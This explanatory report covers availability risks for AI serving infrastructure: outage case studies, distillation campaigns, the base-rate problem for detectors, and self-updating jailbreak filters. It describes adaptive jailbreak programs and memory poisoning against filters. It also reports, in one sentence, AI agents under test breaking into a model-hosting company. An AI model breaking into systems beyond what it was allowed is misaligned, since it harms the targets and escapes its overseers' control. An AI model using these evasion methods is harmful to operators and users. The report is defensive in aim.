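# Defending centralised AI serving infrastructure against sustained, adapting attack

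## What does an AI service depend on, and where can one failure stop it?

An AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude runs a trained model on computers in data centres and returns the model's answers to users over the internet. Engineers call this serving, or inference, to distinguish it from training, which produces the model. The serving infrastructure is the hardware, software, networks and buildings used for this work. Much of it is ordinary cloud computing. The unusual part is the accelerator, a chip (most often a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that performs the many multiplications a model needs far faster than a general-purpose processor.

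A few companies serve AI models to very many users from a few data centres, and every request passes through shared systems that filter traffic, check identity and assign work. A component whose loss alone would stop the service is a single point of failure. Other companies build products on these services, so one such loss can also affect people who never chose the model they were using. Defenders need to know where all of these components are, because an attacker needs to find only one to stop the service, and a patient attacker will watch which attempts fail and change method.

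The main subject here is availability, which a service loses when users get no answer. This can happen without anything being stolen or altered. Theft and tampering are different harms because the service can keep running through both. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that largely determine how the model behaves, without interrupting service, and tampering can make the answers wrong. Both matter here mostly because the measures against them can reduce availability. For example, a strict identity check on every request makes theft harder, but it also adds another system that the service can't run without.

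### The inside of an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the computing side, dividing an AI data centre into four zones. It is the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from NIST, the US standards agency, which invited comments on it from 27 July to 25 September 2026.

The access zone connects the data centre to outside networks. It contains the gateway, which authenticates, limits, filters and routes every request to a model. The management zone contains the machines staff use to configure and monitor everything else. It corresponds roughly to what cloud engineers call the control plane, the systems that configure, schedule and repair the service rather than answer requests. The computing zone contains the accelerators, their fast memory and the links between them. The data storage zone contains model files, training data and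 the documents a model may look up while answering.

Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a "critical security chokepoint" and want operators to monitor it rigorously. Because all requests pass through the gateway, operators can inspect them in one place, but a fault there can also stop them all.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the equipment that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel, which NIST intends to treat separately. Guo and Tomlinson mention that an attack on power or cooling can deny service, and they list insiders and compromised suppliers among the threats, but they leave the controls for these to NIST's separate work. An operator could therefore follow the whole draft and still lose the service to a cooling failure. The draft also leaves gaps in availability, because its material on several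 data centres working together concerns training, and its advice on fault tolerance mostly concerns long training runs, which can restart from a saved state.

A cloud region is a geographical area in which a provider runs a group of data centres. Each region is divided into availability zones, which consist of one or more data centres. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire or an electrical fault in one should leave the others running. Zones do not protect against losing something the whole region shares, such as the routes that carry traffic into it.

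### The path of a request

The easiest way to find single points of failure is to follow one request through the service. OpenAI publishes short write-ups of its incidents, and those from 2026 cover most of the steps. Many examples here come from OpenAI because it publishes these write-ups, which is no evidence that its service is worse than its rivals'. The incidents described are accidents, so they show that a component can stop a service, but not whether an outsider could reach that component.

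The request begins when the user's device looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory, to get its numerical network address. If the records for that name disappear or point to the wrong place, new connections fail everywhere, even if every accelerator is working. Devices and internet providers keep copies of recent answers for a while, which reduces the effect of a short failure but prolongs a failure if the copied answer is wrong.

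Next the request crosses networks that the AI company mostly does not own. To protect against distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which exhaust a service with traffic from many machines or accounts, many services put a filtering company such as Cloudflare in front of their machines or buy similar protection from a cloud provider. Because the filter sits in front of everything else, it can itself cause an outage if it drops legitimate traffic. Something similar happened on 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). An infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to devices that carried traffic into and out of its regions, which disrupted one region. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic DDoS protection activated across more regions and dropped traffic there. A rush of returning traffic may have activated it, though OpenAI does not identify the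 trigger. The disruption lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, with a gap, and lifting the protection was part of the fix.

Filtering companies have a similar problem on a larger scale, because many customers share one network. Cloudflare now releases configuration changes for its traffic-handling products in steps, with health checks along the way, instead of sending them to the whole network at once.

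The gateway must route each request to machines with room for it. On 14 July 2026, a change to web routing at OpenAI sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. For about 40 minutes, affected users could not load ChatGPT or sign in (OpenAI, 2026). Existing safeguards did not limit how much traffic one change could move, so the change caused a disruption without any machine failing.

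The gateway also enforces rate limits, which cap how much each customer may send. These depend on a record of what the customer has already sent, and that record can fail. On 2 June 2026 a faulty configuration exhausted shared infrastructure at OpenAI, and the system behind the limits for Codex, its coding tool, malfunctioned. OpenAI (2026) explained that the service then rejected valid requests as over the limit. Through different dependencies, the same fault slowed the interface for developers and broke logins to ChatGPT. An architecture diagram would show these as separate services, but they all relied on the same underlying infrastructure.

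An AI service checks users' identity repeatedly, not just at login, so an authentication failure can also stop people who have already signed in. When two incompatible configurations met in OpenAI's authentication systems on 19 August 2026, some signed-in users were also unable to start or continue conversations, because the same systems verify sign-ins and requests (OpenAI, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", a design in which no user, device or program is trusted by default and every request needs authorisation. This is sound advice against intruders, but it makes the rest of the service depend on the identity service being available.

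On 19 July 2026, a smaller loss disrupted OpenAI's identity service. One regional copy of a database behind the service became unavailable during maintenance by a cloud provider. OpenAI's analysis (2026) found that the remaining copies in the region could not carry the full load, and that automatic failover, which moves work to a surviving component or site, did not happen on a large enough scale. Protective controls began to reject requests, and engineers moved the traffic by hand. This shortage of spare capacity is part of the question of how to divide a service.

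Users and their software make such failures worse by retrying. If each attempt fails with probability *f* and every client retries until it succeeds, the average request takes 1/(1 − *f*) attempts. At a failure rate of one half the load doubles, and at nine tenths it grows tenfold, which raises the failure rate further. Real clients eventually give up, so the load still rises, but by less than the formula predicts. On 3 February 2026 a configuration change broke logins at OpenAI for most regions for about 50 minutes. In one region, retries overloaded the systems needed to distribute the fix, and full recovery there came almost three hours after the incident began (OpenAI, 2026). In another incident, which began with a brief disruption behind the login system, OpenAI found that its own retry, caching and routing behaviour had amplified the overload.

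The control plane can stop every request, even though requests don't pass through it, because it changes many machines at once and can spread an error to all of them. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration reached a service that supports authentication and other functions at OpenAI, disrupting ChatGPT, the developer interface and Codex. Engineers rolled it back in under an hour. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment restored the same configuration because a bug had disabled the block meant to keep it out, according to OpenAI's account of the two disruptions (2026). Making changes in stages limits this kind of damage. In an earlier case, a deployment deleted a routing resource that conversations needed, and OpenAI paused the rollout before it reached further clusters of machines.

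After the service has checked the user's identity and limits, a scheduler assigns the request to a group of accelerators that already holds the model. The number of requests a group can take depends largely on its KV cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for requests in progress. Some attacks try to fill this cache. If one accelerator fails, its whole group may stop, because the group works as a single machine. The service should continue, because other groups hold the same model. Everyone loses the service at this step only if something affects all the groups at once, such as a scheduler that assigns no work, a faulty software version on every machine, or a power loss at a site that holds most of the capacity. A storage failure does harm more slowly, because groups that are already running can continue for a time without storage, but a restarted machine needs it to load the model.

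The answer then travels back through the gateway, usually in pieces as the model produces them. Operators may check it for forbidden or sensitive content, and often have to log it. If the content check stops working, the operator can withhold all answers or send them out unchecked. Withholding them makes the safety system a single point of failure, while sending them unchecked gives an attacker a reason to break it.

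### Why so much depends on so few sites

All of this would matter less if thousands of independent operators served the same models. Several pressures work against that, beginning with the size of the models. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If one accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need five accelerators, and the requests in progress need more. The accelerators exchange data constantly, so operators pack them densely and connect them with very fast links within a machine and across racks, as Guo and Tomlinson describe. Spreading such a group across a continent would make it much slower.

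Large operators also serve requests more cheaply. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the accelerators often have to read the model's parameters out of memory again. One reading can serve many requests at once, so if it costs *c* and *n* requests share it, the cost per request is *c/n*, until memory for the requests runs out. A small operator with few simultaneous users therefore pays more per request. Large operators also need proportionally less spare capacity, because their demand fluctuates less relative to its average. If requests arrive independently and on average *m* are in progress, the typical fluctuation is about √*m*, which is 10 per cent of the load when *m* is 100 but 1 per cent when *m* is 10,000. The true saving is smaller because requests are not fully independent, as many users start work at the same hour.

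Hardware is also scarce. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply as concentrated and under intense demand. A company that cannot get enough accelerators of its own rents them wherever it can, even from a competitor. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed in 2026 to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the company behind the rival chatbot Grok. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it does not depend on that site alone. Still, two competing services can depend on the same data centre, and a customer who buys from both as insurance may not know it.

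Buildings are exposed to physical damage, which no gateway can prevent. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) recorded that military action affected the infrastructure of large cloud providers in the Middle East in early 2026.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many users within about 90 minutes of each other. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the cause each company gave. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro give further times, all in Pacific time.

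| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue", not further specified |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 6:30 a.m. | about 10 a.m. | An outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. for the first fault; errors recurred later | A routing error |

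Sources differ slightly on when OpenAI's incident ended. ITPro reports that the company marked it as resolved at 9:15, but Engadget and the log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) both give 9:55.

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. Anthropic was an obvious candidate. It rented capacity from SpaceXAI, its errors began within minutes of Grok's, and they affected only some Claude models, which would fit the loss of one site among several. But Anthropic did not name an outside provider. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concluded that nothing had demonstrated a shared upstream failure. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, which drew on reporting by Wired and The Register, largely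 agreed. It said that Memphis could account for Grok and part of Claude but not ChatGPT, and that there was no proof of any link.

There is less evidence for other shared causes. Cloudflare denied having any significant disruption, and ITPro found no reported downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's fault came 80 minutes after Anthropic's. But a routing error can occur without a surge in users, and OpenAI did not mention a surge. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* noted that nobody had publicly identified a DDoS attack or a shared configuration fault as the link.

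So the episode is weak evidence that all three companies share a hidden dependency, and no evidence of an attack. It is better evidence that having several suppliers may not protect a customer from an outage. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, also had trouble that morning and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. When two suppliers fail together, the cause hardly matters to such a customer, but it matters a great deal to the defender, who can arrange a substitute for a shared site but has no such remedy if the failures were a coincidence.

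### How often services fail

Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, has published the most quoted count of disruptions. It analysed about 3.7 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, and defined a major disruption day as one on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports (IEEE ComSoc, *Ookla*, 2026). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

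Claude accounts for most of the eightfold increase. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) attributes 39 of the 51 days to Claude, seven to Gemini, three to Copilot and two to ChatGPT. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT therefore had 12 days between them, up from at most six a year earlier. The figures add each service's days together, so a calendar day on which two services failed counts twice.

NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* stresses that, even for Claude, the number does not measure uptime or server reliability. People report a fault when they notice it and care about it, so a service that gains users will collect more reports of the same fault. If the median covers the whole period, a fast-growing service will cross the threshold more easily towards the end, even if its machines have not changed. A service that normally gets few complaints also needs only a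 small surge to cross the threshold, while ChatGPT, with its many users, needs a very large one.

User reports can also point to the wrong service. On 3 September many people reported trouble with Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage, and CircleID found no matching incident in Google Cloud's history. Some of those users may have encountered a narrower fault. IBTimes Australia reports that Google acknowledged a problem with newly created developer access keys.

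With these reservations, the count helps in judging whether the overlap of 3 September needed a common cause. Claude had a major disruption on 39 of the 90 days in the first quarter, or 43 per cent. If that rate had persisted, Claude would by chance alone have had a major disruption on about 43 per cent of the days when another service failed. This makes coincidence a more plausible explanation than it seemed to many people that morning. It does not settle the matter, because an overlap within the same few hours is less likely than one within the same day, and an overlap of three services is harder to explain by chance than an overlap of two.

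A fault in Cloudflare's network on 18 November 2025 impaired Downdetector's public site and data interface. IsDown's *Outage in Ookla* (2025) lists the incident as lasting about 22 hours. A failure that stops many services at once may therefore also disrupt the tool used to count them.

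## Who attacks AI services, and can they be told apart from customers?

As far as anyone has shown, the outages described so far were accidents. When an outage is deliberate, the attacker may try another method after an engineer removes the cause. The attacker's goal largely determines what they try next and how much of it the operator can see.

### What attackers want

Some attackers want to shut the service down. Guo and Tomlinson describe adversaries who write requests that need an unusual amount of computation and flood the service with them. An attacker can also target the power and cooling or, at the extreme, try to destroy the building, for instance with a drone.

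Other attackers want the model's answers without paying for them. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works like a password and tells the provider which customer to bill. A thief who obtains a key can run up charges on the customer's account or resell the access, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites results from decoy AI services that the company Pillar Security put online. The decoys drew about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days, and the first misuse came nine minutes after a credential was exposed. Decoys attract people who are already searching, so these figures indicate how fast thieves use an exposed key but not how many keys they steal. Keys can also leak through software that their owners trust. In March 2026 a hacking group hid a credential-stealing program in LiteLLM, which developers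 use as a gateway to AI models, and in the security scanner Trivy.

Traffic sent with a stolen key reaches the gateway under an honest customer's name. If the operator revokes the key, both the thief and the customer's product lose access, and the product stays cut off until someone installs a new key.

A competitor may want to copy the model. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means sending very many requests to a rival's service, against its terms, and training on the replies. This produces an approximate copy, so an attacker who wants the exact model has to steal the weights. The service never sends these to customers, so the thief needs a break-in, a corrupt employee or a flaw in the isolation between customers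 who share hardware. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security data centres can cap outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about nine days to transfer out, which gives the operator some time to notice.

Attackers can be AI agents as well as people. According to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

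An attacker's aim also affects how much an operator can learn about them in advance. Key thieves and distillers need the service to keep running, so they may stay for weeks and leave records. Someone who wants an outage has less reason to appear before the day of the attack. Most of the public evidence on how attackers adapt to AI services therefore concerns distillation. That evidence applies only partly to sabotage because, although the same networks of accounts could flood a service, a saboteur may need to succeed only once.

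### How an attacker learns from the service

An adapting attacker tries something, observes how the service responds and adjusts the next attempt. Almost any response helps the attacker. An answer or a refusal shows whether the method worked, and an error message that explains the refusal also indicates what to change. A notice that an account has reached its limit reveals the limit. An immediate ban suggests which behaviour the operator can detect, and even a slow reply may reveal that a request went through an extra check.

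If the rule is simple, the attacker needs very little information to work it out. A yes-or-no response carries at most one bit, so ten responses can in principle distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible settings of a threshold. The operator can make responses less informative by giving vaguer errors, or by banning accounts in batches some time after the behaviour that exposed them. But vaguer errors make it harder for honest developers to learn why their requests failed, and delayed bans leave attackers active for longer.

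Attackers can automate the process of revising an attack until it gets past a filter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* describes a hacking group whose methods resembled those of the Russia-based group Midnight Blizzard. According to Anthropic, the hackers used AI to build a system that detected when security software had flagged their malware and rewrote the code until it passed again. They were attacking Ukrainian officials, not an AI service, but the same process would work against any filter whose results the attacker can see.

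Providers commonly ban bad accounts, and Lee's work suggests why this can fail to reduce an attack much. No public collection of labelled attacks on AI services exists, so Lee simulated a provider and its attackers. When the simulated provider suspends a fraction *f* of a skilled campaign's accounts, each surviving account multiplies its activity by 1/(1 − *f*), up to a maximum of three. Total activity therefore stays constant until the provider has suspended two thirds of the accounts. Lee assumes that the campaign gives up when it has lost 70 per cent of its accounts. At that point the remaining 30 per cent, each three times as active as before, still produce 90 per cent of the original activity. These numbers are assumptions, and real attackers may be less skilled. But an operator who counts banned accounts could believe that an attack is nearly over when its activity has hardly fallen.

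### How fast must the defender be?

Suppose a new rule stops an attack for *a* days before the attacker gets round it, and the operator then needs *d* days to put a working replacement in place. The cycle takes *a* + *d* days, and the service is safe from that attack for *a* of them. The protected share of the time is

*a* / (*a* + *d*).

If each rule lasts two days and a replacement takes five, the share is 2/7, or 29 per cent. Cutting the replacement time to one day raises it to 2/3, or 67 per cent. If replacement still took five days, the operator would need rules that last ten days to get the same gain. Only the ratio of *a* to *d* matters, so if automation speeds up attacker and defender by the same factor, the share does not change.

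The formula measures time, not damage. An attacker can save the heaviest traffic for the unprotected days, and one who wants an outage may need only a single unprotected hour. Also, *d* starts when the attacker gets through, but the operator can start work only after noticing. If a rule lasts 30 days and the operator replaces it four days after noticing the bypass, the share appears to be 30/34, or 88 per cent. If the attacker had already been getting through for 23 days before the operator noticed, the share is actually 30/57, or 53 per cent.

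Those intervals match a case that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its final answer. The operators manipulated conversations with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at low volume on 1 July, surged on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI therefore stopped the campaign within four days of the surge but 27 days after it began. It did not publish a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of that month counts as unprotected.

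According to BusinessToday's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the surge involved more than 4,000 users, and further investigation found over 15,000 who had sent similar prompts. So the operator first noticed the most conspicuous part of the campaign, and found most of the accounts only by searching for similar prompts.

OpenAI closed one route to the hidden reasoning and added checks to withhold output that might expose it. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could not repeat their attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. This is good evidence that a provider can block a known method, but not of how long the fix will last.

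### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The longest public record of attackers adapting to an AI service begins with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run large networks of accounts. Anthropic says these networks have "no single points of failure", and when it banned one account, another took its place. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

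When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows that a large campaign can change direction within a day once its operators have chosen a new target. People often quote it as a measure of how fast attackers adapt, but MiniMax was reacting to a product launch, and finding a way past a new defence may take longer.

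A case from the summer comes closer to showing an attacker react to a defence. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), which summarises a later Anthropic report, the Chinese company Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened its protections. The new protection seems to have worked where Anthropic applied it, but an operator that measured only attacks on Fable would have recorded a success and missed the move to Opus 4.6.

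That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its distillation figures are much larger than February's. unwire.hk gives 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, compared with 3.4 million in the February disclosure, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, compared with 150,000. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, exceeded 151 million exchanges in three months. Anthropic had already described tighter checks in February on the kinds of account that resellers most often abused. The published counts are not enough to tell whether those checks failed to hold the campaigns back for long or Anthropic became better at finding traffic that was already there.

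Dividing requests by accounts shows how differently these campaigns spread their traffic. The averages below assume that every account was active throughout the period.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | up to about 860 | The Straits Times |
| Zhipu, 17 days | 273 | over 3.4 million | about 730 | unwire.hk |
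| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | about 6 | unwire.hk |
| Extraction attempts at OpenAI, 2 days | over 4,000 | up to 16,000 | about 2 | BusinessToday |

A limit on each account's requests might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would not have affected accounts that send two or six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in these attributions because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of its case to Moonshot. OpenAI is unsure whether all the operators belonged together, and Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic describes its September cases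 as its most notable, not as typical misuse. For a defender, the accounts' behaviour matters more than who paid for them, and the providers' own records are better evidence of that behaviour.

Attackers who break into systems can also move quickly. Security teams measure the time to exploit, the interval between the publication of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. For a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before its maker knows of it, there is no interval, and the defender's *d* includes the time needed to write a fix. Lee cites a count by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of 90 zero-days in use during 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before. The count doesn't measure speed, but it means that defenders can't rely on a warning period. According to unwire.hk, some intrusions in Anthropic's September report took two or three hours from start to finish, so a defender who needs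 a day to replace a rule would be too slow to stop them, and a single operator could handle dozens of victims at once.

### Why most alarms are false

Replacing a rule quickly is useful only if the operator can tell attackers from customers. This is hard because malicious sessions are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million sessions are malicious, a detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest sessions will raise 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

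In general, if a share *p* of sessions is malicious, the detector catches a share *t* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of alarms that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more attackers hardly improves the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught all 1,000 attackers would still be right in only 9.1 per cent of its alarms. To be right half the time, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), who worked on such detectors at Cisco, which sells them, report the same two difficulties in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*: attacks are a small part of the traffic, and customers tolerate very few false alarms.

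False alarms are also an availability problem. A gateway that blocked every flagged session in the example would refuse ten honest sessions for each malicious one. An attacker who wants an outage could try to cause such refusals by making attack traffic resemble a large customer's. It is safer to respond mildly to a single alarm, such as with a delay or a further check, and to ban only when there is more evidence.

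Operators can get that evidence by looking at groups of accounts. In Anthropic's example, a request for expert data analysis seems harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not look like ordinary work. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Using such signs to choose which accounts to examine raises the share of malicious sessions among them. If one in ten sessions in a suspicious group is malicious, 92 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example are correct, instead of 9 per cent.

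Attackers can also weaken these signs by using requests from real customers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed its own users' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and then trained on them. If so, people with ordinary purposes wrote the requests, so filtering them by content would not reveal the attack. The operator would have to rely on who opened the accounts, how they pay and where the traffic comes from. Content filtering has the same limitation with stolen keys, and in that case the account and payment details are genuine as well.

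### A detector that looks worse than it is

Operators also have to test whether their detectors work, and Lee's simulation shows why this is difficult. It generates sessions for honest users and eight kinds of attacker, including distillers, credential thieves and accounts that flood the service. Some honest users look much like attackers. In Lee's settings, a distilling account runs about four sessions a day and a heavy honest user about five, with similar numbers of requests per session. The distiller differs mainly in its more regular timing, more repetitive wording and steady move into new subjects. The two overlap wholly or partly on six of the eleven features Lee compares.

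Lee trained a standard machine-learning program on these sessions and scored it by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that the detector catches. Making a detector more sensitive usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the score averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing scores about the same as the fraction of sessions that are malicious, which here is a few per cent at most.

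The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which are available only in the simulation, but 0.313 against the labels that an operator would normally hold. Those labels come largely from the operator's own decisions about whom to suspend, so they contain mistakes and arrive late. Lee assumes, for example, that the operator only ever identifies 10 per cent of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. When the detector flags an attacker whom the operator never caught, the session is labelled honest, so a correct alarm counts as a false one. The detector scored 0.609 against labels that investigators had confirmed.

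Lee concludes that operators may badly underestimate how well their detectors work. That is true in the simulation, but a real operator sees only the score of 0.313 and cannot tell whether the detector or the labels are wrong. The argument is best taken as a reason to pay for careful investigation of a sample of sessions, not to trust a detector that scores badly.

The 0.993 also overstates how well the detector would perform on real traffic, because the data are synthetic and, as Lee acknowledges, cleaner. The simulated attackers react to limits and bans but not to this detector, which Lee trained afterwards on the recorded sessions. Malicious sessions are also fairly common in the test data, at 3.2 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 77 per cent of the alarms were correct. If only one session in 1,000 were malicious, about 9 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct,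 as in the example above.

Lee also tested whether the program could name the kind of attack, which determines the remedy. When it chose the most probable category, it almost never chose distillation, because honest sessions are so common that "honest" was nearly always the most probable. It did better at denial of service, scoring 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Giving each category its own threshold, and accepting "honest" only when the program gave it a fairly high probability, raised the average score across categories from 0.295 to 0.489. This is mildly encouraging for availability, since the attacks that threaten it most directly are among the easier ones to recognise, although recognising a flood in time is harder than recognising it in a log.

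### Filters that update themselves

Fixed filters do much worse once attackers adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the filter Llama Guard 3 in front of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, prewritten attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time, while attacks that a program kept revising succeeded 98 per cent of the time. These attacks were jailbreaks, which try to make a model help with something harmful, rather than attempts to stop a service. But the filters sit on the same path as those that protect availability, and in both cases attackers can adapt to the defence.

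Le and colleagues propose a filter that changes too. After each task, a separate call to a language model checks whether the system did something harmful. If it did, the software turns the failure into a short general rule about what to check for and how to respond, and stores it in a library. When a new request arrives, the software adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions. The model's weights never change, so an update needs no retraining.

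Le and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that revise their attacks after each response. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Attack program | No defence | Best other defence | Self-updating defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
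| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The self-updating defence performed best every time, but its lead was large mainly where the unprotected model was weak. On Kimi K3 it beat the best fixed defence by only two to three percentage points. The attack programs were also limited to a set number of tries for each goal, and a patient attacker can make more.

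The design also learns only from attacks that succeed, so each new method has to work at least once, and even one success may be too many if it causes an outage. If the judge misses a successful attack, the system adds no rule against it. In these tests the judge was the same model as the one under attack, so both may fail to recognise the same attacks. Le and colleagues also cite research in which attackers planted false experiences in the memory of a self-updating system, which makes the memory another target.

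A filter can also learn from attempts that it blocked, though these are less informative because they resemble what it already recognises. The Cisco system that Swanda and colleagues describe uses both blocked and missed attempts, which analysts review. It also collects reports of new attack methods every night, and analysts turn the urgent ones into signatures, simple text patterns that the filter can match without retraining. Signatures work best against attacks that reuse a template. Retraining a model on examples of the new method comes later and takes longer, but the retrained model usually recognises more variations. Swanda and colleagues believe that attackers can bypass every current detector under some conditions, so they aim to replace filters quickly rather than build one that lasts.

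Replacing rules quickly is risky because a faulty rule can block honest customers everywhere at once. Swanda and colleagues therefore test each signature against a store of past prompts and release new models gradually, watching for changes in behaviour. This caution is reasonable, since several of OpenAI's outages in 2026 began with a configuration change, but the time it takes is part of *d*. If rules last two days, and an operator needs one day to write a replacement and two more to release it in stages, the operator is protected 40 per cent of the time. Releasing the replacement everywhere at once would raise that to 67 per cent, but a faulty rule could then cause an outage.

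## How is a service kept from being exhausted by traffic?

Traffic can stop a service without anyone breaking into it, if requests arrive faster than some part of the service can handle. Every large website faces floods aimed at its network links and equipment, and specialised companies have long experience in stopping them. AI services have a further weakness, because a single long request can take up as much accelerator memory as thirty short ones. An attacker may therefore be able to exhaust a service with traffic that looks modest from outside.

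### Floods against the network

An attack on bandwidth sends more data than the links into a service can carry. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits a second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 gigabits a second can take most unprotected data centres offline. Attackers can use other people's servers to produce much of this data. In a reflection attack, they send small queries to badly configured servers and forge the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. If each reply is fifty times the size of the query, one gigabit a second of queries produces fifty gigabits a second of replies.

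An attack on connections exhausts the equipment rather than the links. Firewalls and load balancers (which distribute traffic among servers) examine every packet and track open connections, so many small packets burden them more than a few large ones. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries about 800,000 full-sized packets a second, or about 15 million of the smallest. According to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Netscout, this equipment can run out of resources while the link still has room. Some attacks have overwhelmed parts of routers, which can also disconnect customers who were not targets.

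An attack on the application sends complete requests, for example to load a page or ask a model a question. Each request looks valid on its own, so the gateway has to do some work before refusing it. Attackers can also flood the DNS servers that hold a service's address. DNS floods made up 40 per cent of the network-layer attacks (those aimed at links and equipment) that Cloudflare stopped in the second quarter of 2026.

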